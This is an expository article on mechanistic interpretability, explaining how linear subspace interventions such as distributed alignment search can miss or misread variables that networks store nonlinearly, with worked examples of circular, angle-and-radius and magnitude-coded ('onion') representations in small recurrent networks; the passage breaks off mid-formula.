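# Nonlinear representations that linear subspace interventions fail to find

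## What a linear subspace intervention tests, and the two ways it can mislead

A linear subspace intervention tests whether a neural network stores a variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, in a particular flat region of the space of its internal numbers. The region can be a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. A researcher copies the region's contents from the network's run on one input into its run on another, then checks whether the output changes as it should if the region holds the variable. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks reach their outputs, have located many variables this way. But some networks store some variables on curves or in the length of a vector, where no flat region isolates them. A researcher who gets a null result therefore can't immediately tell whether the network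 lacks the variable or they looked for the wrong shape.

### Activations, probes and dictionaries

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and transforms that list in stages, called layers. The list at one layer for one input is an activation, or hidden state. It may have 16 numbers in a toy network and several thousand in a language model. Geometrically, an activation is a point in a space with one dimension per number, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point.

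Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running activation vector, called the residual stream, at each token's position. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back in. Attention layers bring in information from other positions, and MLP layers work on one position at a time. Işık (2026), in *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*, gives a simplified example in which an MLP checks whether the vector contains both "Michael" and "Jordan", and if so adds a vector that means "plays basketball".

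The oldest way to look for a variable in activations is to train a probe, a separate model that predicts the variable from them. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on records of Othello games, stores the board linearly, but the first linear probes suggested nonlinear storage because researchers had trained them to predict the wrong variable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62 to 75% of the time. When the researchers instead trained probes to tell "my stone" from "your stone", relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of seven layers.

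A probe doesn't change the network, so even a perfect probe shows only that the information can be read from the activations. Lee and colleagues distinguish formation (the activations contain the variable in readable form) from use (later layers rely on it to produce the output). Only an intervention gives direct evidence about use.

Sparse autoencoders don't require the researcher to choose a variable in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. The researcher then looks at which inputs activate a direction and tries to name it. A well-known example is a direction in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified it, the model's answers shifted towards the bridge. These dictionaries are also linear tools. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) points out that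 their features, like those of the rotation-based method below, take their values from projections of the activation onto lines.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The preference for linear methods goes back to word vectors, the lists of numbers that earlier language models assigned to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if a fixed step led from male to female. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic generalized this kind of observation into the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. A "feature" here is roughly any property or intermediate quantity that the network computes with.

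Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, pulled apart two readings of that sentence. On the weak reading, some or many features are directions. On the strong reading all of them are, or nearly all. Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, since a long list of linear features does not tell anyone what else is in the network. (The list is also what one would expect from a field that searches mostly with linear tools.)

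One solid counterexample refutes the strong form, at least if "all" is taken literally. Hardly anything can refute the weak form, because its defender can always reply that the nonlinear feature was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want anyone making such a claim to specify the model, the location in the model, the feature and the dataset. That seems right, and it narrows the question to whether this network, at this layer and on these inputs, represents this variable linearly.

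A second ambiguity is independent of the first. The 2022 definition conflated the claim that features are directions with the claim that they are one-dimensional. Chris Olah acknowledged this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), after *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) described features that need more than one dimension, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. Under Olah's revised definition, the vectors of features that are present together add, and a feature's vector gets longer but keeps its direction when the feature is more intense. This definition allows a circle, because each day can have its own direction within a plane, with a stronger "Tuesday" lying further out in Tuesday's direction.

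Scaling is the part of the definition that rules out some representations. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) found that small recurrent networks used the length of a vector to record an item's position in a sequence. Stretching such a vector would change what it means. Olah thought that interpretability researchers could accommodate multidimensional features with little trouble, but that a failure of linearity in this mathematical sense would send them "back to the drawing board".

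Subspace interventions require the variable to have a linear subspace that represents little else. That subspace can have more than one dimension, since a researcher can swap a plane as easily as a line.

### Interchange interventions

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the sentence openings "The key next to the counter", which calls for "is", and "The keys next to the counter", which calls for "are". A competent language model gets both right. One hypothesis is that it works out whether the subject is singular or plural, stores that information, and later uses it to choose the verb.

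An interchange intervention tests whether part of an activation holds a feature, such as the subject's number. The researcher runs the model on a base input, "The key next to the counter", and a source input, "The keys next to the counter", and records the activation in each run at one layer and position. The researcher then replaces part of the base activation with the same part of the source activation and lets the base run finish. If that part holds the subject's number, the model should now continue the base input with "are".

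One pair proves little, because a cruder swap could have the same effect. Copying the entire activation at the last position, for instance, would probably carry over the model's whole prediction for the next word. The test therefore needs many pairs, with different relations between the two inputs. If the source is about dogs and fences, a singular source should leave "is" unchanged, while a plural one should produce "are" without making the model start writing about dogs. For each pair, the researcher finds the right answer by overwriting the variable in the hypothesised algorithm and checking the output.

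### Distributed alignment search

The researcher has to choose which part of the activation to swap. Early work swapped individual neurons, meaning single entries in the list. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a network small enough to check by hand to show how this can go wrong. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only when both are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the input pair by 20 degrees. The network then adds the two hidden numbers, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is positive.

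To test whether the first hidden number holds the first input, we take (0, 1) as the base, with activation (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) as the source, with activation (0.60, 1.28). Copying the first number from source to base gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54. This is below 1.8, so the network outputs "false", where the hypothesis predicts "true". If we instead undo the 20-degree rotation first, the activations become (0, 1) and (1, 1). We then copy the first coordinate from source to base and rotate forward again, which gives (0.60, 1.28). This sums to 1.88, so the network outputs "true". The network does keep the first input separate, in a direction that runs across both neurons.

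Nobody knows the right rotation for a real network in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same paper introduced, learns it:

1. Run the network on the base and the source, and record the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$ at the chosen layer and position.
2. Multiply both by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which turns the axes and leaves all lengths and angles as they were.
3. Overwrite $k$ chosen coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source.
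4. Rotate back, put the result into the base run, and let the network finish.
5. Compare the output with the hypothesis's prediction, and adjust $R$ by gradient descent to make the predicted output more likely. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.

In symbols, the new activation is

$$h' = R^{\top}\big[(I-\Pi)\,R\,h_b + \Pi\,R\,h_s\big],$$

where $\Pi$ keeps the $k$ chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. Since $R^{\top}R = I$, this simplifies to

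$$h' = h_b + P\,(h_s - h_b), \qquad P = R^{\top}\Pi R.$$

In the second form, DAS takes the difference between the two activations, keeps the part that lies in one $k$-dimensional linear subspace, and adds that part to the base. Training learns only the subspace, and the same subspace is used for every pair of inputs.

In standard DAS, the researcher chooses $k$, whereas Boundless DAS (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023, *Interpretability at Scale*) learns it along with the rotation. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) allows any invertible matrix in place of $R$, so the map can stretch and skew the axes as well as rotate them. $R$, or any function used in its place, is called an alignment map.

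The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network gives the output that the hypothesis predicts. The chance score depends on the task, and is 0.50 when there are two equally common answers. Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network that takes four objects and outputs whether the first two have the same relation (equal or unequal) as the last two. They tested the hypothesis that the network computes the two equalities separately. The best rotation scored 1.00 at the first layer, while the best attempt with unrotated neurons scored 0.73.

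### What a failure can mean

In the same network, with the same hypothesis, the best accuracy for a hidden layer of 16 neurons dropped to 0.57 at the second layer and 0.50 at the third, though the network still solved the task perfectly. A curved alignment map scores close to perfectly even at the third layer. Either the two equalities survive there in a form that no rotation can isolate, or the network has already combined them into an answer, as the 0.50 suggests, and the curved map's accuracy comes from the map itself. In the second case, the equalities exist as separate variables only in earlier layers.

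Low accuracy has at least four possible explanations. The network may not compute the variable, or may compute it in different terms from those the researcher chose, as with the black and white stones. It may represent the variable nonlinearly. It may represent it at a different layer or position. Or a good subspace may exist that training failed to find.

A recent null result leaves all four possibilities open. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) includes a search for the carry in four-digit addition, the 1 that passes from one column to the next. Boundless DAS, trained on 1,024 pairs of problems, produced the exact predicted answer for 1 of 64 held-out pairs in one version of the model and 8 of 64 in another. The model may add without a separate carry, the carry may lie on a curve, or the search may have picked the wrong place (it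 settled on layer 7, just before the model computes the digit in question). The rotation may also have been poorly trained, since the activations are about 4,100 numbers long and a rotation in that many dimensions has over eight million free parameters to fit with only about a thousand examples. Accuracy was also poor on the 256 pairs used to choose between training runs, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so the low scores were not just a failure to generalize to new problems.

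A researcher can narrow this list. Searching every layer, if compute allows, checks whether the original search looked in the wrong place. Running DAS on a comparable network where it should succeed helps check whether training was the problem, and Csordás and colleagues did this for their smallest networks. Distinguishing an absent variable from one represented nonlinearly is harder, and more linear searches will not do it.

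### What a success can mean, and the dilemma

High accuracy can also mislead, even when the map is a plain rotation. *Parasite Features* describes a thought experiment in which a language model that matches verbs to subjects correctly is given one extra neuron, which records whether the subject is male or female. The neuron's output isn't connected to anything, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one, and the subject's gender has no influence on its verbs.

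Suppose the alignment map picks the direction halfway between the idle neuron and the direction that controls verb number, and we swap the component along it from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter". Even if the two activations differ only on the idle neuron, the swap shifts the activation along the number direction by half that difference. If the difference is large enough, the verb flips to "are". The result would then wrongly suggest that the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are". The paper calls this kind of false positive a parasite feature. Its experiments also found parasite features in pretrained language models, on agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

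A natural way to find the variables that a rotation misses is to use a nonlinear map. Any invertible function $\phi$ can replace the rotation $R$, with $\phi^{-1}$ to undo it at the end, and a suitable $\phi$ could straighten out a circle or a spiral before the swap. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild conditions, for any algorithm and any network, some invertible map aligns the two with perfect accuracy. The main conditions are that the network solves the task, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at every layer, each possible output can be reached from some activation. The proof shows only that such a map exists, which the paper likens to extreme overfitting, so training may not find one that works on new inputs. Still, learned nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy even on language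 models with random weights.

Researchers who allow only linear maps can miss variables that a network uses. But if they allow any map at all, they can find any variable in almost any network, so finding one tells them nothing. There may be an intermediate class of maps that is flexible enough to find the nonlinear representations a network uses but too restricted to fit ones it doesn't. No accepted principle identifies that class. Researchers had the same argument years earlier about how complex a probe should be, and they never settled it.

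## Geometry: which encodings a linear subspace can and cannot isolate

Researchers call two different kinds of encoding nonlinear. In one, the values of a variable lie along a curve in a small subspace that holds nothing else, so swapping the whole subspace between inputs transfers only that variable. In the other, two variables share a subspace that no linear split can divide between them. Lee and colleagues list an example of each, days of the week on a circle and sequence positions stored by magnitude, as counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis. When a search fails, a slightly larger subspace will isolate the days of the week, but no subspace of any size will separate two variables that are encoded in the second way.

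### A circle in a plane of its own

Suppose a network stores the day of the week as one of seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, in a plane that it uses for nothing else. If Monday is day 0, then day $n$ is at

$$\big(\cos(2\pi n/7),\ \sin(2\pi n/7)\big).$$

This puts Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97), Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43).

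If Monday is the base and Wednesday is the source, swapping both coordinates turns (1, 0) into (−0.22, 0.97), which is Wednesday's point. The same swap works for every other pair of days, and it leaves whatever the network stores outside the plane unchanged. So DAS with $k = 2$ can score 100% here, even though the variable lies on a curve.

With $k = 1$, the swap usually gives the wrong point. Swapping only the horizontal coordinate turns (1, 0) into (−0.22, 0), which is near the centre of the circle, in the direction midway between Thursday and Friday. The network never produces such a point without intervention. Swapping along a line parallel to the chord from Monday to Wednesday would give the right point for this pair, but DAS has to use the same line for every pair. The 21 chords between the seven points run in seven directions, with three chords in each, so any one line gives exactly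 the right point for at most 6 of the 42 ordered pairs of different days.

A real network might tolerate some error. If the later layers pick the day whose direction is closest to the activation's, the horizontal swap gives the right day for 14 of the 42 pairs and ties on two more. A subspace that is too small can therefore get a middling score that jumps when $k$ increases, so it is worth trying several values of $k$ before attributing the errors to curvature. This takes fairly little compute. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, trains only the $k$ vectors that span the subspace, not the whole rotation matrix. But $k$ has to stay below the dimension of the activation space, because a swap of the entire space copies everything and no longer tests whether the network stores the variable separately.

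The right $k$ may also be larger than a plot suggests. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) replotted the weekday and month loops that Engels and colleagues had found in the language model Mistral 7B. The loops look like circles in two dimensions, but in three they weave up and down. One plausible reason is that later layers read activations largely through weighted sums, and a curve that bends through more dimensions lets those sums pick out more sets of days or months. On a flat circle, a weighted sum with a threshold can pick out Saturday and Sunday because they are neighbours, but it can't pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday unless a third dimension separates them from the other days. Swapping only the plane would then leave the third coordinate at the base's value.

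Steering by adding a fixed vector to an activation fails on the circle. "Three days later" turns every point by three sevenths of a full circle, about 154 degrees. The vector from Monday to Thursday is (−1.90, 0.43). Adding it to Tuesday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which lies well outside the circle and points closer to Thursday than to the correct answer, Friday. No single vector works for all seven days. The seven points sum to zero both before and after the turn, so a vector $v$ that moved them all correctly would have to satisfy $7v = 0$, and the zero vector moves nothing. A rotation matrix does move all seven days correctly, and most of what a network's layers do is multiply by matrices. "Three days later" is therefore a linear map, but it doesn't add a fixed vector, as the step from "king" to "queen" does.

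### Two variables in one plane

Now let the plane hold two variables, one as the angle and one as the radius. The base is (1, 0), with angle 0 and radius 1, and the source is (0, 2), with angle 90 degrees and radius 2. Swapping only the angle should give (0, 1).

Swapping the whole plane gives (0, 2), which transfers the radius too. The remaining option is an orthogonal swap along a line, which produces a point that matches the source along the line and the base across it. The step from the base to the new point runs along the line, and the step from the new point to the source is perpendicular to it. By Thales' theorem, the new point lies on the circle whose diameter joins base and source. That circle has its centre at (0.5, 1) and a radius of about 1.12. The target (0, 1) is only 0.5 from the centre, so no swap along a line can produce it.

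No point on the circle is a useful approximation either. The source is the only point on it with an angle of 90 degrees, but its radius is wrong. The only points with radius 1 are the base and (−0.6, 0.8), which has an angle of about 127 degrees.

*Parasite Features* introduced maps that rotate the activation and then apply an invertible matrix to two of the coordinates, which allows skewed swaps as well as orthogonal ones. A skewed swap can produce (0, 1) for this one pair, but no linear swap can swap the angle correctly for all pairs. Any linear swap adds $P(h_s - h_b)$ to the base, for some fixed matrix $P$. If base and source have the same angle and differ only in radius, swapping the angle should change nothing, so $P$ must send their difference to zero. The pair (1, 0) and (2, 0) differs by (1, 0), and the pair (0, 1) and (0, 2) differs by (0, 1), so $P$ must send both of these vectors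 to zero. It then sends the entire plane to zero, and the swap never changes anything.

Polar coordinates solve the problem at once. Re-express each point as

$$\phi(x, y) = (\theta, r),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle and $r = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$. The base becomes (0°, 1) and the source (90°, 2). Swapping the first coordinate gives (90°, 1), and converting back gives (0, 1). This works for every pair of points except at the origin, which has no angle.

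A linear probe would not reveal this problem. A probe that has one direction for each possible angle, and picks the direction that best matches the activation, gets the angle right at every radius. So a variable can be perfectly linearly decodable even when no linear swap changes only that variable.

The general rule is simple. Write $h(a, b)$ for the activation when the two variables have the values $a$ and $b$. A linear swap can put exactly the right activation in place for every pair only if

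$$h(a, b) = f(a) + g(b),$$

where $f$ and $g$ take their values in subspaces that have only the zero vector in common (and, for a rotation, are at right angles). The swap has to carry over every difference that comes from $a$ and ignore every difference that comes from $b$, and this forces the activation to be a sum. Nothing in the rule restricts the shape of $f$, which can trace a circle, a helix or anything else. What breaks it in the angle-and-radius encoding is that the variables multiply: the activation is $r$ times $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained are a learned example of variables sharing directions at different magnitudes, and the next section takes them up.

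The rule is strict because a network could still give the right output from a slightly wrong activation. So a linear search on a shared encoding may score above chance, just as a search with too small a $k$ does.

### Irreducible multi-dimensional features

A successful swap of a plane doesn't show that the plane holds a circle. It could hold two ordinary one-dimensional features side by side. Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, gave a definition meant to tell these apart. They treat a feature $\mathbf{f}$ as a function that assigns a vector of $d_f$ numbers to each input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation $\mathbf{R}$ and shift $\mathbf{c}$ split it into two parts,

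$$\mathbf{R}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{c} = \begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{a}\\ \mathbf{b}\end{pmatrix},$$

whose joint distribution meets at least one of two conditions:

- It is separable, meaning that the parts are statistically independent: $p(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b})$. The paper's example is the latitude and longitude of places.
- It is a mixture, meaning that some share $w$ of the inputs lies in a lower-dimensional flat piece: $p(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = w\,p_1(\mathbf{a})\,\delta(\mathbf{b}) + (1-w)\,p_2(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b})$, with $0 < w < 1$. Here $\delta(\mathbf{b})$ puts all the probability at $\mathbf{b} = 0$, and the two pieces don't overlap. The example is the breed of a dog, with one direction for each breed and only one of them active at a time.

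A two-dimensional feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes its coordinates independent (separable) or puts a positive share of its probability on a line (a mixture). A feature spread continuously around a full circle is irreducible. Knowing its horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible vertical ones, so the coordinates are never independent, and a straight line contains at most two of its points, which carry no probability. Seven equally likely points on a circle do form a mixture on a literal reading of the definition, because a line through any two of them holds two sevenths of the probability.

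In practice Engels and colleagues replace the yes-or-no conditions with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ that any rotation can achieve, and it is zero when some rotation makes them independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a thin flat band:

$$M_\epsilon(\mathbf{f}) = \max_{\mathbf{v},\, c}\ \Pr\!\left(|\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f} + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f} + c)^2\big]}\right).$$

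A good candidate for a multi-dimensional feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, seven exact points on a circle have a mixture index of 2/7.

Both scores describe how the activations are distributed, and the paper lists the lack of any intervention as a limitation. The distribution alone may not show which features a network uses. In a Gaussian cloud that is equally wide in all directions, the horizontal and vertical coordinates are independent, so it counts as two one-dimensional features under the definition. But its angle and radius are also independent, and a network could just as well be using those.

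An appendix to the paper sketches an alternative definition based on swaps. It uses the smallest projection $P$ such that copying the $P$-part of any prompt's activation into any other prompt's run produces the first prompt's output. If this $P$ has more than one dimension, the representation is multi-dimensional. The definition requires the smallest $P$ because copying the whole activation always passes. Engels and colleagues preferred the statistical definition because the swap-based one needs a chosen set of prompts, so it can't be used to search for features without knowing what to look for. But someone testing a particular variable can choose suitable prompts, and for that purpose the swap-based definition seems closer to the question.

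### Linear without being one-dimensional

Chris Olah proposed a definition for Anthropic in which features can be added together and keep their meaning when scaled. Under this definition, each day on a circle defines a ray from the origin, so a change in meaning requires a change in angle.

The older evidence still holds because it concerns individual rays, and each ray behaves like a one-dimensional feature. A probe for "is it Tuesday?" and a vector that makes an activation more Tuesday-like both concern a single ray. The circle is a continuous family of these rays, none of which is special. Olah worries less about extra dimensions than about a failure of addition or scaling, which would reopen questions as basic as "how should we think about weights?"

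Engels and colleagues accept the distinction. The published version of their paper calls their features linear because they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and nonlinear only because that subspace has more than one dimension. By their account, then, the circles they found, which are the best known in language models, are not a counterexample to linearity in Olah's sense.

It doesn't follow that a linear swap can isolate everything about such a feature. Modell and colleagues write the multi-dimensional version of the hypothesis as

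$$\Psi(x) = \sum_{f} \rho_f(x)\, v_f(x),$$

where $\Psi(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, $\rho_f(x)$ is a non-negative number for how strongly feature $f$ is present, and $v_f(x)$ is a vector of length 1, inside the feature's own subspace, that gives its value. In the ordinary one-dimensional hypothesis, $v_f$ never changes. When it does change, strength and value are a radius and an angle, and no linear swap can change the day while leaving its strength alone. Usually this is harmless, since a researcher who swaps Tuesday in for Monday can live with getting Tuesday's strength as well. It stops being harmless if the network also uses the radius for something else.

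*How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) tests for rays by projecting activations onto their tangent spaces, which should keep rays and delete circles. The tangent space at a point contains the directions in which the point can move slightly without leaving the set of activations that the network produces. A point on a ray from the origin can move only along the ray, so its vector already lies in the tangent space and the projection leaves it unchanged. On the unit circle, the tangent at (1, 0) is vertical, so projecting (1, 0) onto it gives zero.

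The experiment used a network with a 16-dimensional residual stream, trained both to add numbers modulo 53 (keeping the remainder after division by 53) and to reproduce eight mostly inactive inputs. The network used two circles for the addition. Keeping only the tangent part of each activation left the reproduction almost perfect but reduced the addition to chance. Keeping only the perpendicular part preserved the addition but badly damaged the reproduction. The result was clean, but the conditions favored the test, because the network had room to keep everything at right angles and near-perfect circles are the ideal shape for it. The test also wouldn't detect the angle-and-radius encoding, because points in that encoding can move both sideways and outwards, which makes the tangent space the entire plane, so the projection removes nothing.

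### One curved feature or several straight ones

A circle on a plot may consist of several separate features. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on lists of which of 10,000 common words occur in chunks of Wikipedia text. The vectors it learned for the twelve months formed a circle, because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same chunks. But each month was a separate feature that could be on or off, and a linear decoder recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. Twelve such features don't fit in a plane. The circle is a projection onto the two directions in which the vectors vary most, so swapping only the components along those directions between two inputs would not swap their months.

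Prieto and colleagues contrast this with a network trained on modular addition, where a circle appears even though no two numbers occur together more often than chance. The network stores the cosine and sine of an angle because it computes with them, and a weighted sum can read off either one. Keeping only the directions for these values left accuracy at 94%, while removing them cut it to 3%.

If cosine and sine are each linearly readable, the circle could be counted as two one-dimensional features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) defends the broader claim that curved structure is consistent with one-dimensional features as long as those features can reconstruct it. This is hard to dispute as a claim about reconstruction, since any plane has a pair of axes, but it is less convincing as a claim about use. The cosine alone can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, and if a network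 never uses it without the sine, there is little reason to count them separately. Olah suggests continuity as a further clue. If midnight at the end of Tuesday falls between Tuesday and Wednesday on the circle, the network seems to represent time continuously, rather than as seven labels that happen to form a ring.

### Which curves refute the linear hypothesis

Whether a linear swap can isolate a variable is a separate question from whether the variable's encoding is linear in Olah's sense. For example, a flat spiral might encode the number $n$ at an angle of $36n$ degrees and a radius of $1 + n/10$. The numbers 3 and 13 then lie in the same direction, at radii 1.3 and 2.3, so stretching the vector for 3 turns it into 13, which violates the scaling condition. But if the plane encodes nothing else, swapping the component in that plane still replaces one number with another.

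| Variable and encoding | Can a linear swap move it alone? | Does stretching keep its meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Day, as an angle at fixed radius | Yes, with $k = 2$ | Yes |
| Day, as an angle, with its strength as the radius | No, the strength comes too | Yes |
| Whole number, on the flat spiral | Yes, with $k = 2$ | No |
| Tens digit, on the same spiral | No | No |

So an irreducible circle refutes the linear representation hypothesis only if the hypothesis requires every feature to be one-dimensional. The counterexamples to Olah's version are encodings in which the same direction means different things at different lengths, such as the spiral and the magnitude-coded sequences. A circle around the origin only requires a larger subspace. In a swap, a larger subspace is also enough for any curve that has a subspace to itself, including the spiral.

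The last two rows of the table describe the same activations. A linear search can find the whole number in a plane, but it fails to isolate the tens digit at every $k$ because the digit shares its directions with the rest of the number. A linear search can therefore fail because of how the researcher divided up the variables, even when all the information lies in a plane that the search could easily find.

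## Small recurrent networks that store a sequence by magnitude

In 2024, Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat a list of random tokens. A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and updates a single activation vector, its state, at every step. When the list ends, that vector must contain all the information needed to repeat the list. In the smallest networks, a linear search of the final state did not find the tokens. This can't be because the networks never stored them or stored them somewhere else.

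### The repeat task and the update gate

Each list had one to nine tokens, drawn at random from 30 symbols with repeats allowed. A special marker followed the last token, and the network then had to output the list in order, receiving each token it produced as its next input. This feedback, called autoregressive decoding, turns out to be very important. The networks were trained on a million lists and tested on 5,000 new ones. They had between 48 and 1,024 dimensions, with five training runs per size. The smallest networks repeated 95% of the test lists perfectly, the 64-dimensional ones 97%, and the larger ones nearly all.

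The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs). At each step $t$, a GRU computes a candidate vector $u_t$ from the current token and the previous state, and then blends it into the state:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The update gate $z_t$ has one number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the state. An entry whose gate is 1 takes the new value and loses the old one, and an entry whose gate is 0 ignores the new token.

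Suppose that all the gates are at 1 for the first token, 0.1 for the second and 0.01 for the third. The first candidate enters with weight 1, and the next two steps multiply it by 0.9 and 0.99, which leaves 0.891. The second enters with weight 0.1 and ends at 0.099. The third ends at 0.01. If the gates had stayed at 0.5 instead, the final weights would be 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, so the newest token would be the largest. A gate that closes step by step makes the earliest token the largest, which is convenient for a network that has to output the earliest token first. (This simplifies a little, because each candidate also depends on the tokens before it.)

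### Two linear hypotheses

Csordás and colleagues first guessed that the final state has a separate linear subspace for each position in the list. They tested this with a variant of DAS that learns a rotation and which rotated coordinates belong to each position. Some coordinates can belong to no position, in case the network uses them for something else, such as the length of the list. To produce the list "b d a c", for example, they could start with "e d f c" as the base and swap in the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 from the source "b g a h". The intervention succeeded only if the network then output the whole target list.

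This worked almost perfectly in the largest networks and not at all in the smallest. The second hypothesis was that the networks store pairs of neighbouring tokens. A network with feedback can use such pairs because, after outputting "d", it can find the stored pair that begins with "d" and output the other member. On its own, this would fail on a sequence such as "d a d c", where two pairs begin with "d", so the network would also need a way to handle repeats. Under this hypothesis, replacing one token means swapping two pairs, and the source must have the same tokens as the base on either side of the replaced token.

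| Hypothesis tested | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| One subspace per neighbouring pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Magnitude layers | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Each column is a network size, and each number is the share of interventions that produced the right list. The top row is a somewhat harder test because it replaces about half of the positions at once, while the other two rows replace one. This difference can't explain the gap at 64 dimensions, because the search for pairs also replaced a single token and scored only 0.01.

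Both linear hypotheses failed for the small networks, so the researchers looked at the gates. In a 1,024-dimensional network, the gates for different entries closed abruptly at different positions, and each entry froze with the token arriving at that moment. One subspace per position was therefore visible directly in the gates. In a 64-dimensional network, all the gates closed together and gradually. This suggested the third hypothesis, that the network writes every token into the same directions and marks each token's position by magnitude. The researchers called this an onion representation.

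### A three-token onion

Take a network with two dimensions and two tokens, $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 1)$. Let it write the first token at scale 1, the second at 0.1 and the third at 0.01. The list "a, b, a" is then

$$1\cdot(1,0) + 0.1\cdot(0,1) + 0.01\cdot(1,0) = (1.01,\ 0.1).$$

The larger coordinate identifies the next token when reading the list back. The first coordinate is larger at the start, so the first token is $a$. Subtracting $a$ at scale 1 leaves (0.01, 0.1), where the second coordinate is larger, so the next token is $b$. Subtracting $b$ at scale 0.1 leaves (0.01, 0), so the last token is $a$, and subtracting it at scale 0.01 leaves (0, 0). Feedback makes this possible in a real network because each output token comes back as an input, which the network can use to subtract that token's contribution.

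Swapping a coordinate to change one position can disturb all three. The base's first coordinate, 1.01, records every position that holds an $a$. If the source is "b, a, b", stored as (0.1, 1.01), copying its first coordinate into the base gives (0.1, 0.1). This removes $a$ from positions 1 and 3 and adds one at position 2, where the second coordinate still records a $b$. The result doesn't correspond to any three-token list, because the coordinates of every such list add up to 1.11.

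Rotating the axes first doesn't help. Two lists that differ only in position 1 have states that differ by $(1, -1)$ or its negative, and two lists that differ only in position 2 have states that differ by a tenth of that. A linear swap applies a matrix $P$ to these differences. To change position 1 alone, $P$ would have to leave $(1, -1)$ unchanged and send $0.1\cdot(1,-1)$ to zero, and no matrix does both. The state is a sum with one term per position, and the swap fails because those terms lie in the same directions, rather than because variables multiply, as they did in the angle-and-radius encoding.

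The onion representation also violates Olah's scaling condition, because multiplying the vector for "b in second place" by ten gives the vector for "b in first place".

The scales need to be far enough apart that later tokens can't outweigh the one being read. If each scale is $\gamma$ times the previous one, all the later tokens together contribute at most

$$\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

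of the current token's size, and this is below 1 whenever $\gamma$ is below 0.5. Csordás and colleagues built an idealized network of this kind with $\gamma = 0.4$, in which training adjusted only the token vectors and the output layer. All five training runs reached perfect accuracy on new lists.

Numerical precision limits how long the sequence can be. At $\gamma = 0.4$ the ninth token has a scale of about 0.0007, but in the 16-bit format that Csordás and colleagues tried, numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. The GRUs still worked in that format. The researchers think the networks may spread the information over many redundant entries of the state, but they didn't measure how much an onion representation can hold.

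### Replacing one layer

The intervention for the third hypothesis replaces the token at position $j$ by adding a scaled difference between two vectors:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot \big(E[\text{new}] - E[\text{old}]\big), \qquad s_j = g\odot\gamma^{j} + \beta j + b.$$

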